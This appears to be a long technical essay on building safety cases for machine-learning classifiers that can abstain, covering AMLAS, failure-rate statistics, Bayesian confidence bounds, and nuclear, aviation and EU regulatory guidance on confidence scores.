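A learned monitor can also help if it checks for something the classifier doesn't. If the training data contained no oil leaks, the classifier has no good basis for classifying one, but a familiarity check like Gu and Easwaran's can trigger an abstention because the leak is unlike the training data. In the tables from Khokhar and colleagues' tests, the input processor rejected between 82% and 100% of the unfamiliar cases, while the output processor rejected at most 4%. The doubt about how they trained the checker applies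 to these figures too.

The objection is harder to answer when the shared data are wrong rather than missing. Suppose doctors mislabelled a rare tumour as harmless in hundreds of training scans. A new scan of the same type of tumour would resemble those scans, so the check would let the classifier's wrong answer through. Detecting the error would take outside evidence, such as a biopsy.

Guards with hand-written rules avoid the problem of bad training data. Rules cannot fully describe a pedestrian, but they can catch some of a detector's errors. One rule might reject a detection of a pedestrian moving at 100 km/h. Another might slow the car when a radar detects an object that the camera has missed, whatever the object is.

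## The case for a safety case built on counted failures and staged evidence

Every design in the previous section depends on claims that need evidence, such as that the guard doesn't fail together with the sensor, or that the car can still stop once the classifier abstains. Assurance engineers, who assemble this evidence into a safety case, treat a classifier's own confidence as at most one piece of evidence, because the score comes from the component they are assessing. To decide how far to trust a score of 99%, they look at where the training data came from and how often the finished classifier failed on cases its developers had never seen. They also check how the rest of the system responds when the classifier abstains.

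AMLAS, a method from the University of York, organises this evidence by stage of development. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe its six stages in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, using as an example a detector that finds stop signs in a car's camera images. They don't discuss abstention, but each stage extends easily to a classifier that can decline to answer.

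### The six stages of AMLAS

The first stage, scoping, starts from the hazards of the whole system. A car that misses a stop sign may hit another car, and one that brakes for a sign that isn't there may be hit from behind. Paterson and colleagues derive three requirements from assumptions about speed, braking and frame rate. The detector must find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

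The 95% is less lax than it looks because the car sees each sign many times. If the frames were independent, the chance of missing a sign in five consecutive frames would be 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. But a branch that hides the sign in one frame probably hides it in the next, so the developers can't simply multiply the per-frame probabilities. If the classifier can abstain, they must also establish during scoping how a run of abstentions affects the vehicle.

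In the second stage, developers turn these requirements into quantities they can measure on a model. Paterson and colleagues ask for a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and misplaced boxes. But a detector that finds 92% of the signs and never reports a false one can score 0.92 and pass, even though it misses more signs than the original requirement allows. Paterson and colleagues do ask developers to show that the threshold satisfies the original requirements. A classifier that abstains needs separate limits on dangerous confident errors, on other errors and on abstentions. The limits should also hold in rain, fog and glare, because a classifier that abstains on 5% of inputs overall could still abstain on almost everything in fog.

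In the third stage, developers show that their data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In the stop-sign example, the photographs come from Germany, so the developers must remove signs that don't exist on British roads. They also add synthetic images because too few photographs show heavy rain. If the classifier can abstain, the data must include enough rare and ambiguous cases to test whether it abstains on them. AMLAS also requires separate data sets for development, internal testing and verification, and the people who develop the model must not help manage the verification data.

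The fourth stage covers learning. Developers log each decision and its reason, then choose among the candidate models that meet the requirements, weighing missed signs against false detections. The abstention threshold is part of the model, so developers should set it at this stage, whatever statistical bound they use. If someone adjusts it after seeing the verification results, those results no longer count as an independent test.

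Verification, the fifth stage, deliberately uses difficult cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light. Some tools can also prove that fog below a certain density will not change the classifier's answer on any of the test images. For a classifier that can abstain, it would be useful to find the density at which it starts to abstain and the density at which it starts to give wrong answers, and the first should be lower.

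The verification set contains so many difficult cases that its error rate does not measure the error rate in use. A safety case that states a failure rate therefore needs a second test set, in which each kind of case is as common as it is in use.

The last stage is deployment. The car's computer may store the model's weights at lower precision than the developers' computers. This shifts the probabilities slightly and can move cases across the abstention threshold, so engineers have to repeat the tests on the installed hardware. They must also test the response to an abstention from end to end. Monitoring continues after that, because new hazards appear in use. The developers' original hazard analysis for a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer missed the possibility that the system would correctly report cancer but mark too little of the tissue, which a count of right and wrong classes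 would have recorded as a success.

### A sketch for a level crossing

Take an invented module at a railway level crossing. After the barriers close, it examines a camera image and reports "clear" or "blocked", or abstains. Only "clear" allows the signal to turn green. After an abstention the signal stays red, and a signaller looks at the picture and decides. An outline of the safety case might be:

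| Stage | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The dangerous error is "clear" with something on the crossing | Hazard analysis, including what happens when abstentions pile up at rush hour |
| Requirements | "Clear" in at most 1 in 1,000 closures with an obstacle; abstention in at most 10% of all closures and 30% of those in fog | Calculation from the accident target for the whole crossing |
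| Data | The images cover pushchairs, fallen cyclists and animals, by day, at night and in fog | Counts for each combination; a second person relabels a sample |
| Learning | The developers fixed the threshold before verification | Development log |
| Verification | The limits hold on cases the developers never saw | 2,995 obstacles without a wrong "clear"; at most 80 abstentions in 1,000 ordinary closures and 45 in 200 foggy ones |
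| Deployment | After every abstention the signal stays red and a signaller responds within 60 seconds | Tests on the installed equipment, timed drills, operating logs |

The first requirement counts errors only among closures with an obstacle, because otherwise a module could meet a selective risk target without ever detecting anything. If something is on the crossing once in 2,000 closures, a broken module that always reports "clear" would be wrong in only one answer in 2,000, which meets a target of one in 1,000.

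The deployment evidence is the weakest part of this sketch, because a timed drill shows that the signaller responds but not that they judge a foggy picture correctly.

### How many tests a failure rate needs

The 2,995 in the table comes from the first section's formula for the chance of passing n independent tests without a failure, (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, that chance must be no more than 5%:

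n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3. A claim of one failure in 1,000 requires 2,995 tests without a failure, and a claim of one in 10,000 requires about 30,000. If one test fails, the first claim requires about 4,740 tests in total. These figures assume that the developers fixed the abstention threshold in advance.

Whether an abstention counts as a passed test depends on the claim. The level-crossing claim is about failure on demand, and each closure with an obstacle is a demand. If the signal reliably stays red after an abstention, the module has not failed, so 2,995 obstacles are enough even if it abstained on some of them. The separate limits on abstention prevent a module from passing by always abstaining.

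Only answered cases count as evidence for a claim about selective risk. Collecting 2,995 answers takes 2,995/0.9, or about 3,330 cases, at 90% coverage and 5,990 cases at 50%. The developers also need to use the coverage for the kind of case the claim is about. A module might answer 90% of all closures but only 60% of those with an obstacle, so collecting 2,995 answers for closures with an obstacle would take about 4,990 such closures.

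The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, modelled an assessor who has some doubt about this. As the run of clean tests grows, the assessor's worst-case confidence first rises, then falls, eventually towards zero. A very long run without failure can also mean that conditions have stayed easy, and more tests under the same conditions cannot rule this out, so three thousand closures during one dry June would be weak evidence about closures in November.

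### Failure rates too low to test

Some systems would need more tests than anyone could run. Airliner flight controls often have a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same rule, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one aircraft or 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined whether other evidence could fill the gap. They considered reliability growth modelling, which extrapolates from the way failures become rarer as engineers fix faults. They also considered calculating a system's reliability from that of its parts, and arguing from good engineering practice. They found limits to each. Combining them raises the level of reliability an assessor can justify, but not enough, and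 they concluded that no solution existed for systems that rely on complex software.

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for the safety of electronic control systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

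A simple calculation shows why past success is weak evidence of future success. Suppose an assessor starts by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After n successes and no failures, the chance that the next m demands will all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 10,000 demands without a failure, the system therefore has about an even chance of completing another 10,000 without one.

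Learned classifiers reach the practical limit much sooner than flight controls do. For the level crossing, 30,000 labelled closures with an obstacle would be hard to collect and would support a claim of only one failure in 10,000. Designers who need a lower rate have to combine the classifier with other equipment, such as a radar, and show how often both fail together.

### Starting from what the assessor already believes

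The assessor in the last calculation treated every failure probability as equally plausible, which gives even odds that the system fails more often than it works. That is absurdly pessimistic for a module that has passed through five stages of AMLAS. A more realistic prior would give more weight to low failure probabilities, but a complete prior assigns a weight to every possible value, and no assessor has evidence that detailed.

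Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements of prior belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000". Many priors are consistent with these statements, and the method uses the one that leads to the worst conclusion.

Suppose the level crossing's assessor makes this statement and wants 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most one in 1,000. The worst prior puts the 90% at exactly one in 10,000. Within the range the assessor believes in, this value makes a clean test record least likely, so such a record supports it least. The other 10% goes just above one in 1,000, the value that explains a clean record best while still missing the target. After n tests without a failure, the assessor's confidence is at least

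0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This reaches 95% confidence after 830 tests, compared with 2,995 for testing alone. If the assessor's initial confidence is 50% instead of 90%, it takes 3,270 tests. Evidence from development can replace more than 2,000 tests, but only if the assessor can justify the 90%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses the same type of bound, with one statement about an engineering goal and another about the lowest possible failure probability.

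The second statement matters as soon as a test fails. After one wrong "clear", the worst prior is the one that places the 90% at a failure probability of exactly zero. A perfect module could not have made that error, so the assessor's confidence falls to zero, and no number of further tests restores it. To avoid this, the assessor needs grounds for saying that the module was never perfect. Those grounds are fairly easy to find for a classifier, since even the best pedestrian detectors keep making errors on standard tests.

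Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how much a complete prior can add without evidence. To reach a chance of about 99% that the next 46 demands will all succeed, an assessor with the "equally plausible" prior needs 4,602 demands without a failure. An assessor who accepts only the total weight that prior gives to each of three ranges of failure probability (below one in a million, between that and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000) needs 46,861. Both assessors give the three ranges the same weights, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from the shape of the first assessor's prior within those ranges.

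Even a cautious calculation can be too optimistic if the log omits the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026) considered a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can miss a danger or intervene needlessly, but many logs record only that it failed. In one scenario, the assessor reaches 95% confidence after about 900 billion failure-free decisions, and then one failure occurs. If the log gives the type of failure and the assessor has evidence of a minimum rate for each type, regaining that confidence takes about 10 trillion more failure-free decisions. Without the type, the calculation gives roughly a thousandth of that number. A level crossing could not supply nearly that many decisions, but its log should still record each closure as right, wrongly clear, wrongly blocked or abstained.

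The log must also include a credible account of what the right answer was. If the monitor intervenes and the car brakes safely, nobody can observe what would have happened without the intervention. Analysts must reconstruct it from sensor data, and Salako and Muhammad's model does not account for errors in those reconstructions.

### Weighting errors by how often each situation occurs

The initial confidence has to come from somewhere. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, propose to get it from the evidence of each development stage, and define the quantity it should be about:

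failure probability = Σ (1 if the answer to x is wrong, otherwise 0) × (probability that x occurs in use)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. The second factor is the operational profile, which describes how often the system will receive each input. A classifier has no single failure probability without an operational profile, because it fails more often where difficult inputs are more common.

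In Zhao and colleagues' example of initial evidence, a verification tool proves that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. If these proven regions cover all but a share ε of the inputs that occur in use, the failure probability is at most ε. This assumes that the tool works correctly, that the network classified the input at the centre of each region correctly, and that every other input in the region belongs to the same class. The assessor's doubt about such assumptions gives the remaining probability, such as the 10% above, though Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a rigorous way to quantify that doubt. Their illustration uses inputs on a line, where a few regions can cover most of the length. A camera image has perhaps a million dimensions, and small regions around any realistic number of images would cover almost none of that space.

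*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) presents a version that doesn't need such proofs. The method divides the input space into small cells, each meant to contain inputs of only one true class. For each cell, it estimates how often its inputs occur in use and what share of them the classifier gets wrong. Multiplying these two estimates for each cell and adding up the results gives the probability of misclassifying a random input. Checking only whether a cell contains any errors would reveal little about risk, because for a large classifier it nearly always does.

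The level crossing shows what the weighting does, with three very large cells and made-up figures:

| Conditions | Share of closures with an obstacle | Wrongly reported "clear" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 70% | 0.01% | 0.007% |
| Night | 27% | 0.05% | 0.0135% |
| Fog | 3% | 2% | 0.06% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.08% |

The total meets the limit of 0.1%. Fog accounts for 3% of the cases but about three quarters of the errors. In a winter with twice as much fog and correspondingly fewer clear days, the total rises to 0.14% and exceeds the limit, although the module has not changed.

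A test set in the same proportions would hide much of this. Of 2,995 obstacles, about 90 would be in fog. If the true error rate in fog were 2%, the chance of seeing no errors among those 90 would be one in six. Even a clean result would support only a claim that the error rate in fog is below 3.3%. The developers would do better to test many more foggy cases than the operational profile calls for and apply the weights afterwards.

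### Updating confidence during operation

An operational profile can change after the safety case is complete, so two methods from 2026 update confidence with evidence from use. Both employ subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After r successes and s failures, the usual formulas are:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

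uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to one. With no observations, the opinion is all uncertainty. The estimated success rate is the belief plus half the uncertainty, so with little evidence it stays close to 50%.

*CUBICS* gives each operating situation its own "opinion", which includes an estimated success rate and an uncertainty. It applies this method to a program that finds people in photographs taken from cars. Over all conditions, the program found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or 65%. In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 of 22, which gives an estimated rate of 25% and an uncertainty of 0.083, about a thousand times that of the overall figure. When the situation is uncertain, the method splits the evidence between the possible situations according to their probabilities. With an 80% chance of rain, for example, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain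 and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather.

The developers conclude that the foggy situation needs either more data or a restriction on use, and group it with situations where performance looks adequate but uncertain. This is too lenient. If the 22 cases are independent, the 95% upper limit on the detection rate is about 42%, which is enough to establish that the program performs far worse in fog than overall. More data would make the estimate more precise, but is very unlikely to show that the program performs adequately in fog.

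The number of situations also grows quickly. Six conditions with four levels each produce 4,096 situations, most of which would contain hardly any cases. The method also gives old evidence as much weight as new evidence, so a recent decline can be hard to see after years of good results.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, address slow reactions like this. Their example is a program that detects traffic cones at roadworks. It found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in testing, a rate of 95.7%. In simulated driving, a monitor checks ten frames at a time and records a violation for each frame in which the program missed at least half of the nearby cones. With ordinary counting, adding ten failures to the test results would lower the estimated rate by less than half a percentage point. Under their rule, frames without violations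 raise the belief gradually, while each violation immediately moves some of the belief to disbelief.

This is a sensible design for an alarm, since a sudden run of violations may mean that something has changed. But Herd and Heinemann call the rule "explicitly non-Bayesian", and after a violation the belief is no longer an estimate of how often the program finds cones. A safety case could use the belief as a trigger for restricting the system, but should not present it as a failure rate.

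Both methods depend on knowing the right answer. In the cone simulation, the computer knew it because it had placed the cones. At a real level crossing, the signaller's checks would supply answers for the closures where the module abstained, but nobody routinely checks the closures it called "clear", which is where the dangerous errors are. If one closure in 2,000 had an obstacle and the module wrongly called one in 1,000 of those "clear", it would make one such error in two million closures. A hundred crossings with 100 closures a day each would produce about two a year, and reviewers who checked a small sample of the "clear" answers would probably never see one. Operation can therefore provide plenty of evidence about the abstention rate and the fog, but the railway still has to stage obstacles to measure the rate of wrong "clear" answers, which matters most.

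### What the standards ask for

Two documents from 2024 apply to this kind of argument. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI and functional safety in any industry. It is a technical report, so it sets no binding requirements, but it describes risk factors and methods, including conventional safety functions that supervise AI-controlled equipment. ISO/PAS 8800 covers road vehicles, and Salako and Muhammad describe it as a framework for building convincing safety claims about AI that adapts and extends the existing car standards for faults and for poor performance without a fault. Paterson and colleagues list it among the guidance that AMLAS has supported.

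Neither document gives a general maximum for confident errors or abstentions. Developers have to derive their own limits from the system's hazards, and the argument supporting those limits has to account for uncertainty. ISO and IEC planned ISO/IEC TS 22440, a three-part successor to the technical report, to turn the report's descriptions into requirements.

### Whether the numbers are falsely precise

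Critics object that a figure for confidence in an argument looks like a measurement but is an opinion. This objection has little force against the figure of 2,995 tests, which follows from a stated calculation. Anyone can challenge the calculation's assumptions by asking whether the tests were independent and resembled real use. The objection is much stronger against the assessor's 90%, because no experiment produced that number.

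The problem grows when an argument combines many such numbers. Suppose a safety case rests on ten claims, all of which must be true, and an assessor has 95% confidence in each. If the claims are independent, confidence in all ten is about 60%. It could be as high as 95% if the claims tend to be true or false together, or as low as 50% in the worst case. Nobody knows how strongly the accuracy of the labels depends on the quality of the hazard analysis, for example, so a single figure such as 60% would be unjustified.

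Zhao and colleagues point out that everyone who makes a decision based on a safety case has to judge how confident to be in its claims, whether they express that confidence as a probability or as "high", "medium" or "low". An assessor who writes "high confidence" may mean 80% or 99%, and readers can't calculate what difference that makes. Herd and Heinemann note that in a purely qualitative argument, counter-evidence can only refute a claim or leave it unchanged, so assessors can't record that a bad month in operation has slightly weakened the claim.

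These numbers are better used to find out which disagreements matter. Two assessors of the level crossing may disagree over whether their initial confidence should be 50% or 90%. If the railway can run only 830 tests, the decision depends entirely on that opinion, and the safety case should record this. If it can run 3,270 tests without a failure, both assessors will accept the module without having to settle their disagreement.

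## Nuclear safety advice: a confidence score is not a probability

A safety case based on counted failures hardly needs the classifier's own confidence score. Adelard, a safety consultancy that is part of NCC Group, has advised Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, to leave the score out of reliability calculations altogether. Its report, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (4 March 2026), describes a confidence value as "at best an approximation that should not be interpreted as a probability" and says operators should not rely on it while the system is running.

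### What ONR has adopted

ONR commissioned the report and published it as research, so it is not binding. It appears on ONR's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* page alongside a companion document, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which proposes a research programme.

ONR's own findings come from a seven-month "regulatory sandbox", in which regulators and nuclear companies worked through planned uses of image classifiers. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports no fundamental conflict between these plans and existing regulation, but states in a disclaimer that the findings are not a formal regulatory position. In May, ONR (2026) added that an independent team will decide on any real system under existing policy.

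That policy calls for two kinds of evidence about a computer-based safety system: that its developers followed good practice at every stage, and that an independent assessment found the finished system fit for its purpose. Adelard expects both for AI systems but doubts that either can be convincing. Good practice for training models is still changing, and an independent assessor can do little with a trained model except test it from outside. Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software, for which ONR's limit is one failure in 10,000 demands.

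ONR is a little more hopeful. It accepts that research has not yet found suitable ways to assure AI whose failure would have serious consequences, but it sees signs that a well-designed surrounding system could make some applications safe enough.

### Why Adelard distrusts the score

Developers can calculate confidence by training the model to output a score with its answer, using the strength of the winning output, or checking whether the answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. Adelard objects that the score is almost always part of the model or dependent on its outputs, so it is as hard to assure as the model. Adelard also finds little evidence of how such scores relate to the chance that an answer is right.

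The dependence is most harmful when a model has learned the wrong thing. Adelard gives the example of a model meant to find abnormalities in medical X-rays that instead learns to recognise the name of the hospital that sent most of the positive cases. Such a model would probably be very confident about any film from that hospital, and slightly altering the film would not change its answer as long as the name stayed legible. Splitting one collection of films into training and test sets would not expose the problem, because the same names would appear in both.

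Adelard adds that trained models sometimes fail far from the boundary between classes, where engineers would not think to look. As explained in the first section, a classifier is often most confident far from the boundary.

### Three monitors and their weak points

Adelard finds a weakness in each of the three kinds of automatic check it discusses, which match the environment, health and behaviour guards in the safety-case template described earlier.

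The permitted conditions for an environment monitor are often easier to state than to check. A specification may require good lighting, for example, but current technology may be unable to judge whether a photograph is well enough lit. The classifier also has unwritten limits that come from its training data, and a monitor that looks for inputs unlike those data has to learn from the same data. Adelard therefore advises against relying heavily on monitors to detect unfamiliar inputs. It wants developers to make the classifier more robust and to work out in the hazard analysis what happens when an unfamiliar input goes undetected.

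Adelard's advice about robustness is the weaker of its two suggestions. The same limits on testing make it hard to show that a classifier copes with inputs nobody anticipated, and Adelard does not explain how a developer would do it. Its suggestion to change the surroundings is more practical. If the operator installs lamps and a light sensor, a simple device can confirm that the lighting is good enough.

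Confidence scores and abstention based on them count as health monitors, so the objection that the score depends on the model applies to both. Adelard's wording is broad enough to cover Bayesian averages and ensembles as well as the output of a single network.

A behaviour monitor generally cannot compute the right answer, because if a conventional program could do that, the AI would be unnecessary. It can only enforce limits on the AI's output, and limits tight enough to guarantee safety may exclude the outputs that made the AI worth using. Limits are even less effective for a classifier, because "no defect" is always a permitted answer.

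In the route map, Adelard calls a failure undetectable if the output is plausible but wrong and nobody notices until it starts to harm other parts of the plant. Many confident errors fit this description. Adelard grades the risk from a failure with a minor effect on safety functions as low if the failure is detectable and medium if it is not. For a failure with a significant effect, the grades are medium and high. The grading ignores how often failures happen, because Adelard thinks this may be too hard to determine, especially for unfamiliar inputs. This is a large gap, because the same failure would get the same grade whether it happened once a day or once a century.

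### Three claims about the whole system

If the classifier has no usable reliability figure, the safety argument has to come from the rest of the system. Adelard allows three claims, and a safety case can use different ones for different hazards:

- The system tolerates the failure: no hazard follows, whatever the classifier outputs.
- Other components prevent the hazard: a wrong output could do harm, but a monitor, a conventional device or a person stops it.
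- The benefit outweighs the risk: some wrong outputs may do harm, but the AI prevents or reduces greater risks.

Tolerance is the easiest claim to understand, but it is not enough to justify a system. Adelard points out that if every possible output is safe, a random number generator would be just as safe, so the operator must still show that the AI is useful. The prevention claim covers the fail-controlled designs described earlier, as long as the check does not share the classifier's errors. If prevention relies on a person, they must be able to recognise the error and have time to bring the system to a safe state.

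The benefit claim depends on the UK's general test for industrial risk, which requires the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A company must take a further safety measure unless the money, time and trouble involved are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This standard goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment about a death in a coal mine. The remaining risk must also be tolerable, however expensive it would be to reduce.

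Under ALARP, the company must therefore compare its plan with the alternatives, rather than meet a single failure rate for the classifier. ONR lets companies count risks over a plant's whole lifetime and at related plants, so a system that adds a small risk today could be justified if it speeds up the clean-up of an ageing facility. Because AI is new and there is little operating data to support such comparisons, ONR suggests extra protection may be appropriate during commissioning and early operation.

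### The claims applied to weld inspection

One use from ONR's sandbox shows what each claim would require. Rolls-Royce Submarines and NNB Generation Company, which is building the Hinkley Point C power station, are considering AI to read radiographs of welds. A missed defect, such as a pore or unfused metal, could lead to a radioactive leak. One classifier would sort the films into "cleared" and "with defects", and another the defects into "acceptable" and "actionable". A qualified radiographer would review every film with an actionable defect but only a sample of the cleared films.

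The target is to detect at least 90% of actionable defects, demonstrated with 95% confidence, which ONR describes as the current industry standard. By the usual formula for independent tests, demonstrating this requires 29 test defects with no misses, or 46 with one miss. If 100 of 10,000 films contain actionable defects and the classifier only just meets the target, it misses the defects in ten films, which are then cleared.

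The tolerance claim holds for false alarms, because a radiographer checks the film and only time is lost. The amount of time is hard to predict because the developers trained and tested the models without any images of normal welds. For missed defects, the claim holds only if the AI is a second reader. If a radiographer reads every film first and the AI can only add warnings, its failure to warn leaves the radiographer's decision unchanged. Adelard suggests a similar arrangement, but warns that people may come to rely on the AI to catch their mistakes and lose their skills.

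Rereading a sample of the cleared films is not enough to support the prevention claim. If the radiographer rereads 5% of them, there is a 40% chance that the sample includes at least one of the ten missed defects. Sampling is more useful for noticing that the classifier has become much worse. To prevent leaks, the company would need a different kind of inspection, such as ultrasound or a pressure test, and evidence that that inspection finds the defects the classifier misses.

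ONR's sandbox also covered nuclear waste sorting, where a gamma detector provides a physically different check. As ONR describes it, however, the detector verifies the items the AI has identified, and the AI's detection performance is currently about 80%. The company would still need to show what happens to the items the AI misses.

To support the benefit claim, the company must compare the AI with radiographers. Suppose that radiographers working alone would miss 15 of the 100 weld defects. The AI misses ten, which looks like an improvement, but ALARP also requires the company to consider having both read every film. If their errors were independent, an average of only 1.5 defects would get past both. If every defect that the AI missed was also too faint for the radiographers, ten would get past both, because the radiographers would catch nothing that the AI had missed.

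ONR roughly estimates that the AI system would benefit a typical new-build project by £20 million, and much of that would presumably be lost if radiographers had to read every film. The company would have to show that this cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk from the defects that a second reading would catch. To show this, it needs a trial in which people and the AI read the same films.

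A confidence score could still help to choose which cleared films the radiographer rereads. If these rereads are added to the checks that the safety case already relies on, an unreliable score wastes the radiographer's time but does not weaken the case. But if a high score is the reason for skipping a check, the case depends on the score, and Adelard's objection applies in full.

### Earlier advice to the same regulator

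Adelard's previous report for ONR, *The impact of AI/ML on nuclear regulation*, which it began in 2020 and finished in June 2021, gives more support for using reliability figures than the 2026 report does. It already argues that defects can go undetected between test cases and that no feasible number of tests would cover the inputs. But it also has an appendix, with no equivalent in the 2026 report, on ways to increase reliability claims, including conservative Bayesian inference (see the previous section).

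In 2021, Adelard considered ONR's safety principles sound but thought the guidance beneath them needed interpretation for AI. Progress has been slow. The route map schedules its first phase of research for the next one to two years, and in 2026 Adelard judged that the nuclear industry was still early in that phase.

In September 2024, the UK, US and Canadian nuclear regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It sets out high-level principles and grades uses of AI by how independently the AI acts and how serious its failure would be. In a passage that Adelard quotes, the regulators worry that people may second-guess an AI system, or trust it so completely that their checks become worthless. They suggest that systems may need alarms for questionable performance and features that indicate uncertainty. ONR likewise lists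 visible levels of uncertainty among the things that help people trust a system the right amount.

The regulators therefore want operators to see how unsure a system is, while Adelard warns against relying on confidence scores, the most common way of showing this. Adelard is not entirely consistent, since it also lists a degree of confidence among the information that could help an operator verify an output. Showing a score is compatible with the warning if operators check outputs with low scores and don't treat a high score as permission to skip a check. An operator who has seen "99%" next to hundreds of correct answers may find it hard to keep checking.

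### Scores with a measured error rate

Adelard's advice is right about a score that nobody has tested. It is harder to say whether it applies when someone has fixed a threshold for the score in advance and counted the errors above it on independent cases, as the statistical bounds described earlier require.

The best argument for using such a score is that the evidence comes from testing rather than from the model. If a laboratory collects 300 new films with actionable defects and the classifier confidently clears none of them, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that the classifier will confidently clear fewer than 1% of such films. This supplies the evidence that Adelard finds missing. It also deals with the dependence between the score and the model, because any flaw they share would show up in the count if the test films triggered it.

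Parts of Adelard's own reasoning support this argument. Adelard considers it practical to treat an AI component's failures as random because engineers cannot trace them to causes. Engineers ordinarily estimate the rate of random failures by counting them. Adelard's glossary gives an estimated probability as an example of a confidence measure. The 90% target for weld inspection is also a measured rate.

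Adelard's best reply is that the 300 films will rarely be independent and representative. Careful manufacturing makes real weld defects scarce, so developers may have to use films from other applications or synthetic images, as ONR acknowledges. If synthetic defects look subtly different from real ones, and the laboratory uses them for both training and testing, it will not be able to detect the problem from the count. Retraining also invalidates the old count, because even a change in the order of the training data can significantly alter the model.

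Adelard is correct that a score of 99% on one film does not establish a 99% chance that the weld is sound. However, engineers can reasonably use the measured error rate for scores above the threshold in a reliability calculation, for the conditions that the test films cover. If Adelard's advice against basing reliability calculations on "any" confidence value extends to this rate, it is too broad.

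A manufacturer might be able to collect a few hundred real weld defects, enough to support a 1% limit on the failure rate. For a system that shuts down a reactor, the required failure rate would usually be too low to demonstrate this way, and the designers would have to rely on Adelard's three claims.

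## Aviation, medical-device and EU rules on confident errors

Adelard advised Britain's nuclear regulator to keep confidence scores out of reliability calculations. Aviation and medical regulators are more willing to accept a confidence score or a "no result", as long as the developer declares what it means and tests it. But none of them sets a general limit on how often a classifier may be confidently wrong. Much of what they have published is guidance or proposals, not law.

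### Confidence scores in the cockpit

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's aviation safety rules. In 2020 and 2021, it worked with the Swiss company Daedalean to study a neural network that the company had developed to detect other aircraft in camera images. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) presents the conclusions. The document is research, and its disclaimer rules out any expectation about future certification.

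Cima and colleagues treat the network as a sensor. Its readings are right on average, but any single one can be wrong, so engineers need an estimate of the likely error. With an ordinary sensor, they can repeat the measurement and see how much the readings vary. A trained network always gives the same output for the same image, so Cima and colleagues suggest comparing successive video frames, adding noise to the image or running several networks. Engineers can also train the network to output its own uncertainty.

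When the network gives a 70% probability that an object is a helicopter, engineers can treat this as a 70% chance of being right only if the network is calibrated. Cima and colleagues cite research that found neural networks from 2005 were well calibrated, while larger, more recent ones were poorly calibrated. They advise developers to always check calibration.

Their formal definition of calibration works for two classes but not for three or more. It counts a prediction as correct only if the network assigns the true class a probability above 50%. In one of their own examples, the network assigns 30% to background, 30% to helicopter and 40% to fixed-wing aircraft, so it predicts "fixed-wing". The definition would count this prediction as incorrect even if the image showed a fixed-wing aircraft. With three or more classes, engineers should count a prediction as correct if the most probable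 class is the true one.

This position is milder than Adelard's because it lets engineers treat a score as a probability once they have tested it, though only for images like those in the test. Cima and colleagues accept a network's own estimate of its uncertainty only where the training data are adequate, and they leave Bayesian methods to future work.

Errors can also come in runs. Tracking software combines many frames to follow an aircraft, and the usual methods assume that errors in successive frames are independent. This is reasonable when an odd pattern of pixels causes the error, since the pattern will probably be gone a moment later. It fails when the aircraft flies in conditions that were rare in training, because the network may then be wrong in frame after frame. An average error rate over all flights can hide a high error rate in such conditions, so Cima and colleagues want developers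 to measure errors separately in different parts of the operating range.

### Recognising an unfamiliar image

Every performance guarantee in the EASA and Daedalean work assumes that the images captured in flight come from the same population as the training and test images. This is difficult to check because a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, and many statistical tests for comparing populations work poorly with so many. Cima and colleagues therefore recommend running the tests on a much shorter description of each image.

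The simplest description is a list of measurable conditions, such as altitude, speed, time of day, brightness and contrast. Developers set the expected range and distribution of each, then compare them with what the aircraft meets in flight. They should also measure some conditions in separate parts of the image, because glare can hide an aircraft in one corner of a picture whose average brightness is normal. In one of the document's examples, a helicopter takes up a single pixel of a 12-megapixel image.

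A list made by people will leave out conditions they didn't think of. The alternative is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image to a few numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. It tends to rebuild images badly when they are unlike those it was trained on, so a large difference between the original and the copy can serve as a warning. However, the compressed numbers are hard to interpret.

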